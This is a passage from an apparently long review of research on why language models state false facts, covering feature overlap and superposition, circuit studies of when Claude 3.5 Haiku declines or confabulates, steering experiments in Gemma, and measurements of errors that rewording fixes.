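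They also picked out interfering pairs that appeared in both small models and tested them on much larger ones, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 billion. The larger models' outputs shifted in the predicted way. The associations should not have carried over if they depended on each model's random starting weights, as the interference weights did in Olah and colleagues' copying networks, so something in the training text presumably produces them. Gong and colleagues could find an indirect connection in meaning for only a minority of the pairs, and the language models they presented the pairs to mostly failed to recognise one either.

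The tests on larger models used gradients and inserted text, not dictionary directions. The gradient method worked almost regardless of overlap, so the transfer to larger models is better evidence that different models share odd associations than that they share the same overlaps. The inserted text is more relevant to the crowding account. Starting a prompt with a passage that activates one dictionary entry also moved the predictions towards the unrelated target, which suggests that input text can cause interference without anyone editing the activations.

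### Overlap that follows meaning

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied overlap between features with related meanings. They built 28 directions from pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel or beautiful and ugly. For each direction, they took the difference between the two words' vectors in the model's embedding table and averaged it over ten pairs. They compared these directions with survey ratings of 301 words on the same 28 scales.

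In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, many pairs of directions were almost perpendicular, but a large share had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. The more similarly people rated words on two scales, the more similar the scales' directions tended to be, with a correlation of 0.76.

The researchers then tested whether the overlap affected the model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one scale's direction by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model about a different scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also led the model to call it kinder. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between their directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about ten percentage points in the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, and was smaller but still clear in the 12 and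 27 billion parameter models. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

A lack of room doesn't easily explain this overlap. A space with more than a thousand dimensions can hold 28 perpendicular directions, and scales such as good to bad are common enough that a crowded network should separate them before rarer features. The overlap also seems to carry information. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes correlations between directions across the vocabulary, agreement between the word vectors and human ratings fell by about 20% on average. This overlap resembles the one between "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

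The results for unrelated and related features are compatible, because one study tested pairs of features selected for their unrelated descriptions and the other tested scales that people use to judge things. Neither measured how much of a model's total interference is between related features. That share matters for hallucination because overlap between related features should produce plausible errors, such as a wrong but similar city, while overlap between unrelated features should more often produce strange ones. Confident falsehoods are usually plausible, which fits overlap between related features better, but a wider model wouldn't necessarily have less of that overlap.

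### Training a model to overlap less

If interference makes a model less accurate, reducing it should help. Miller and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They continued training an existing autoencoder, which had a dictionary of 65,536 entries, with a penalty on the squared overlaps between the dictionary's directions. They then fixed the directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. All input to the later layers passed through the dictionary, with at most 20 entries active for each token.

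The earlier bound on total overlap implies that this many directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least about 0.02. Their overlap was highest with no penalty, and a stronger penalty brought it closer to this minimum.

Penalising overlap didn't significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at any strength of the penalty. But it did make interventions more precise. In 3,960 test cases, the researchers replaced the entry for one first name with the entry for another. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Other measures were less consistent. The strongest penalty made the answers after a swap slightly more similar to the original answers, but the two weaker penalties made them less similar.

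The model may have had little harmful interference to remove. With only 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions, even random directions would produce fewer than one false activation per hundred tokens at the threshold of 0.5. The limit of 20 may have prevented more interference than the penalty did. The task was also narrow, and maths problems contain the facts needed to solve them. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way from the start could store as many facts or recall them more accurately.

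### Whether large models use superposition at all

All these studies either assume that the models have features in superposition or interpret their results that way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Neither polysemantic neurons nor dictionaries of meaningful directions prove superposition, because both can arise without it.

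The survey also lists evidence that some representations aren't single directions, which makes features harder to count. For example, the small networks of Prieto and colleagues arranged the months in a circle. The same activations can be described as twelve overlapping features in two dimensions, which is superposition, or as a single two-dimensional feature, the time of year, which is not superposition.

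The output layer provides the strongest evidence of crowding because the number of tokens is undisputed. Liu and colleagues found that no token's vector has a length near zero, and concluded that the models represent every token. This establishes overlap but not recovery, which superposition also requires. Models produce a huge variety of tokens in practice, which suggests that recovery usually works too. There is no undisputed list of features for the middle layers, where a model would look up a fact.

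Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to within a chosen tolerance, divided by the layer's number of dimensions, m. Perpendicular directions can give a packing degree of at most 1, so a higher value would demonstrate that the layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has dimensions.

To measure crowding fairly in a language model, a researcher would have to choose the properties in advance instead of taking them from a learned dictionary. No property could be a combination of the others, or "red square" would count as a third feature alongside "red" and "square". The decoder would have to be simple, such as a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so that it couldn't compute properties that the layer doesn't represent. To show that the model uses the properties, the researcher would also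 have to change them in the activations and check that the output changes as expected.

The usual test, a purely linear readout, can't provide this evidence if the properties are uncorrelated, because the R² recovery scores of all the linear readouts then add up to at most the number of dimensions, m, for the same geometric reason that capacities do. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so at most 853 uncorrelated properties could reach a score of 0.9, for a packing degree of 1.11. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two linear scores of 0.5 add up to 1, which is the limit for one dimension.

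A packing degree well above 1 would show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, but not that this makes the model less accurate. Testing whether it does would still require varying a language model's width while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

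## What happens inside language models when they state false facts

Researchers can also start from a false statement and work backwards to find which features produced it. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, are sparse and often have a recognisable meaning. They could then graph which features strengthened or weakened which others for a single prompt. They found one group of features that determines the answer and another that controls whether the model answers at all.

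### Declining by default

The researchers asked Haiku about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When they gave it the start of a sentence about his sport, outside the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When they asked about his sport in the chat format, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to avoid such guesses.

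The graphs suggest how the model came to decline:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question about sport activates features that push the model to name a sport. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh them.
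4. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features that favour declining, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers strengthened or weakened groups of features and checked whether the answer changed.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
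| Jordan's sport | Weaken the "known answer" features | Sometimes gives words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen the "unfamiliar name" features | Doesn't decline |

The first two results are good evidence that the "known" features affect whether the model answers, but the third doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get clear effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

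### A familiar name without the fact

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. The researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer when they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

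Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that favour declining to answer. Weakening these "known" features enough made the model decline, and strengthening them for Batson made it invent an answer.

| | The model has the fact | The model doesn't have the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Right answer (Jordan's sport) | False answer (Karpathy's paper) |
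| Unfamiliar name | Declines, although it could have answered | Declines (Batkin's sport) |

The lower left case follows from the explanation, but the researchers didn't report an example of it.

In the Karpathy error, the model answered when it should have abstained. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also reward guessing, which would make such failures more common.

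Overlap between features isn't needed to explain this case. The "known" features correctly marked Karpathy as familiar, but familiarity with a person is a poor guide to knowing a particular fact about them.

A shortage of memory doesn't obviously explain the error either. Recording which of 16 facts a model has about each of a million people takes at most 16 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would use 8 million parameters, or 0.1% of a model with 8 billion. A simpler possibility is that the model learned nothing more precise than familiarity because familiarity predicted correct answers well enough during fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't test this.

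Overlap could still cause such errors for other names. If the vector for an unfamiliar name overlapped heavily with the vector for a famous one, the famous person's features might become active and suppress the default. Sharing a first name isn't enough, since the model declined to answer about Michael Batkin. No one has yet shown that overlap triggers the mechanism, but researchers could test this with made-up names that increasingly resemble real ones, as Kaplan and colleagues did with places, and measure how active the "known" features are and how often the model answers.

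### Related features in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had already used sparse autoencoders to find related features in Gemma 2 2B. Some responded to entities the model could recall facts about and others to entities it couldn't, most clearly at layer 9. Changing these features affected whether the model attempted to answer a question about the entity.

An informal follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, had mixed results. It used the base model, which had not been fine-tuned as an assistant. The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport but not in the same sentence about Batkin, then added them to the Batkin sentence at different strengths.

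| Strength of the added features | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |

This shows that Jordan's features can produce a false statement about someone else. But those features probably include what the model has stored about Jordan, so they might make "basketball" more likely even if the model had no general signal for familiarity. The Haiku experiment is better evidence of such a signal, because strengthening the "known" features there made the model name seemingly random sports.

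The experimenter also looked in Gemma for a general signal that a name is known, and found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the made-up names. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by only 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 features chosen at random, so these shared features don't seem to act as a switch. The base model also didn't decline to answer by default, which fits the view that fine-tuning adds this behavior.

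In Arabic, the model gave Dubai the highest probability, 32%, as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Adding the Eiffel Tower's features to a sentence about a made-up tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%. So the features of a familiar name can also make a wrong answer more likely for an unfamiliar one.

### When the wrong answer takes over

The mechanism in Haiku helps explain why a model answers, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a fast pathway, driven by words that often appear together, can override a slower one that uses the context. One example is a question about a technology entrepreneur called Elon Ganor. "Elon" and "tech" activate such a strong association with Elon Musk that the model names Musk instead.

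Their method combines several existing techniques:

1. Find the parts of the model that most affect the output, and the concepts involved.
2. Insert activations from those parts into other prompts to measure how the representation of each concept changes from layer to layer.
3. Identify the words in the prompt that led to the error.
4. Combine the results into a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for every link.

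They then calculate what share of the total strength belongs to links that support the correct interpretation:

$$\text{DSS} = \frac{\text{strength of the correct links}}{\text{strength of all active links}}$$

DSS stands for distributional semantics strength. Suppose a question mentions a trunk in a forest. If the link from "trunk" to "tree" has a strength of 2 and the link to "car" has a strength of 3, the DSS is 0.4, and the wrong meaning dominates.

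In one example, Qwen 3 was given a prompt about a river, but the word "bank" also suggested money. The money meaning began to compete with the river meaning at layer 15. By layer 28, the score for the river meaning had fallen sharply and the money meaning was stable. Bhatia and colleagues call this the commitment layer and describe the error as inevitable from there. But they locate the layer by where the scores settle, which is weaker evidence of inevitability than trying and failing to correct the answer in later layers.

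They also found a correlation of −0.863 between DSS and the rate of hallucination, so differences in the score account for about 75% of the variation in that rate. However, they calculate the score from the final layer, after deciding which links are correct. A low score therefore means that the wrong concept is already stronger than the correct one just before the model answers, so the correlation would probably be strong whatever caused the error.

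Bhatia and colleagues also compared the method with other ways of explaining a model's output. On a benchmark of errors in using context, they report an average faithfulness score of 0.71, against 0.59 for the best single alternative. But part of that score depends on whether the explanation leads to the correct conclusion, which seems an odd requirement for explanations of wrong answers.

They acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two pathways and call their account a testable hypothesis. The crowding account also requires something to raise a wrong candidate above the right one. But a model could learn to link "trunk" to "car" from how often the words appear together, however much spare width it has. Most of their examples also contain the information needed to answer, so they aren't closed-book errors, though the question about Ganor comes closer to being one.

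### Interference and objects that aren't there

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. This error, called object hallucination, differs from a closed-book error because the answer contradicts the input. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that interference between features may cause it.

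Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and selected two groups of entries. One was most active on a particular type of task, and the other separated reasoning questions from plain image descriptions. Changing only the first group raised accuracy on Zhou's test questions by 0.4 percentage points. Changing both groups lowered it by 1.7 points, although Zhou matched the overall size of the two changes. On NLVR2, an existing set of questions about pairs of photographs, changing the first group raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and changing both lowered it by 6.3.

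The average directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of −0.33, so they partly cancelled. Zhou hypothesises that this weakens the useful signal, and that the model's next normalisation step, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size, then amplifies the remaining noise. The model would then spread its attention over the whole image and fall back on objects that text usually mentions.

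The accuracy results don't test this chain of events, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question wrongly without inventing an object. Zhou proposes future work comparing rates of object hallucination with the amount of interference. A later passage in the paper describes the opposing directions as a driver of hallucination, though that comparison hasn't been made.

The experiment is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, Zhou's formula multiplies the selected features by 2 when applied to the first group alone and by 0.5 when applied to both groups together. The loss of accuracy could then come from weakening features the model needs, since setting the first group to zero changed 57% of the model's answers.

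However, the formula may not describe what Zhou's code does. Under the formula, a factor of 1 should change nothing, but in another layer it reduced accuracy by 16 points. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the results are weak evidence that two useful groups of features interfere when both are strong.

### Errors that rewording can fix

If interference depends on which features a question activates, rewording the question should sometimes remove the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives an idea of how often it does. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B closed-book questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model was wrong, they repeated the question in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing each word.

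If any of these attempts corrected an error, the researchers counted it as a semantic illusion, described earlier. They counted the remaining errors as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted doubt at least once, and as confabulations if it never did. The table shows the results with ten rewordings.

| Instructions used | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
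| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, and one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Adding one instruction reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of the wrong answers without changing the models' weights or, therefore, the overlap between their stored features. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model could express doubt when prompted. This fits the finding in Haiku that whether a model answers is partly separate from which answer it gives.

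The 32% includes every question on which a model expressed doubt in at least one attempt, so it is not the rate at which the models abstained. The researchers also filtered the questions to build a controlled dataset, so the shares may differ in ordinary use.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the semantic illusions. A model that guesses a birth month at random, independently each time, has a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Most trivia answers are harder to guess than a birth month, and the researchers checked that their rewordings didn't give the answer away. Still, the models recalled even these answers unreliably. When the researchers tried 30 rewordings, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of them for the median semantic illusion, and Llama on 13%.

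### Which errors interference predicts

Cross-talk from other active features could produce semantic illusions. In the earlier example with 20 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the cross-talk in one readout had a standard deviation of about 0.14. The difference between the readouts of two answers would then have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the wrong answer's readout is 0.2 higher before cross-talk, and each wording activates an unrelated set of features, the right answer would have the higher readout on about 16% of wordings.

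That is close to the measured 13% and 17%, but the agreement is weak evidence because a different lead would give a different percentage. Any other source of variation between wordings could also have the same effect.

Cross-talk between stored facts would instead produce confabulations. Rewording the question about Ana wouldn't change the overlaps in the matrix memory, so the memory would return "June" every time. Missing coverage would produce the same pattern, except for lucky guesses.

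Interference can therefore cause either kind of error, but so can other things. A more direct test would compare the wordings that produce correct answers with those that produce wrong ones. If interference between active features is responsible, the failing wordings should activate more features that overlap with the wrong answer.

Attempts to correct the errors suggest that many confabulations reflect missing knowledge. The same study tested seven methods that use signs of uncertainty to find errors. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The researchers suggest that this rate is still low because the added information often didn't include the missing fact.

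Among the methods based on uncertainty, those that read the model's internal activations caught the largest share of confabulations, and those that relied on its wording caught the smallest. A model's activations may therefore contain signs of ignorance that its answer doesn't show. However, a method that flagged every answer would catch every confabulation, so judging these methods also requires knowing how many correct answers each one flagged.

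### Accuracy and abstention in larger models

Comparing models of different sizes could help test the crowding account, but only if researchers measure accuracy and abstention separately. Many studies of hallucination don't make this distinction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reviewed 91 papers and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose we ask two models 1,000 questions each, and both answer 60% of the questions for which they lack the facts.

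| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it has, and answers correctly | 400 | 700 |
| Facts it doesn't have | 600 | 300 |
| False answers | 360 | 180 |
| Abstentions | 240 | 120 |

The larger model gives half as many false answers but is no better at abstaining. Someone who counted only false answers might wrongly conclude that it is more cautious.

If real models followed this pattern, either less crowding or greater memory capacity could explain the gain in accuracy equally well, since larger models usually have both more width and more parameters. The rate of unwarranted answers would stay constant despite the extra width, which would be evidence against overlap as the main reason models fail to abstain.

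A falling rate wouldn't establish the opposite, because developers may also fine-tune their larger models differently. The rate could even rise with size. A larger model recognises more names, so more of the facts it lacks will be about people it recognises. The mechanism in Haiku is most likely to allow a false answer when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested.
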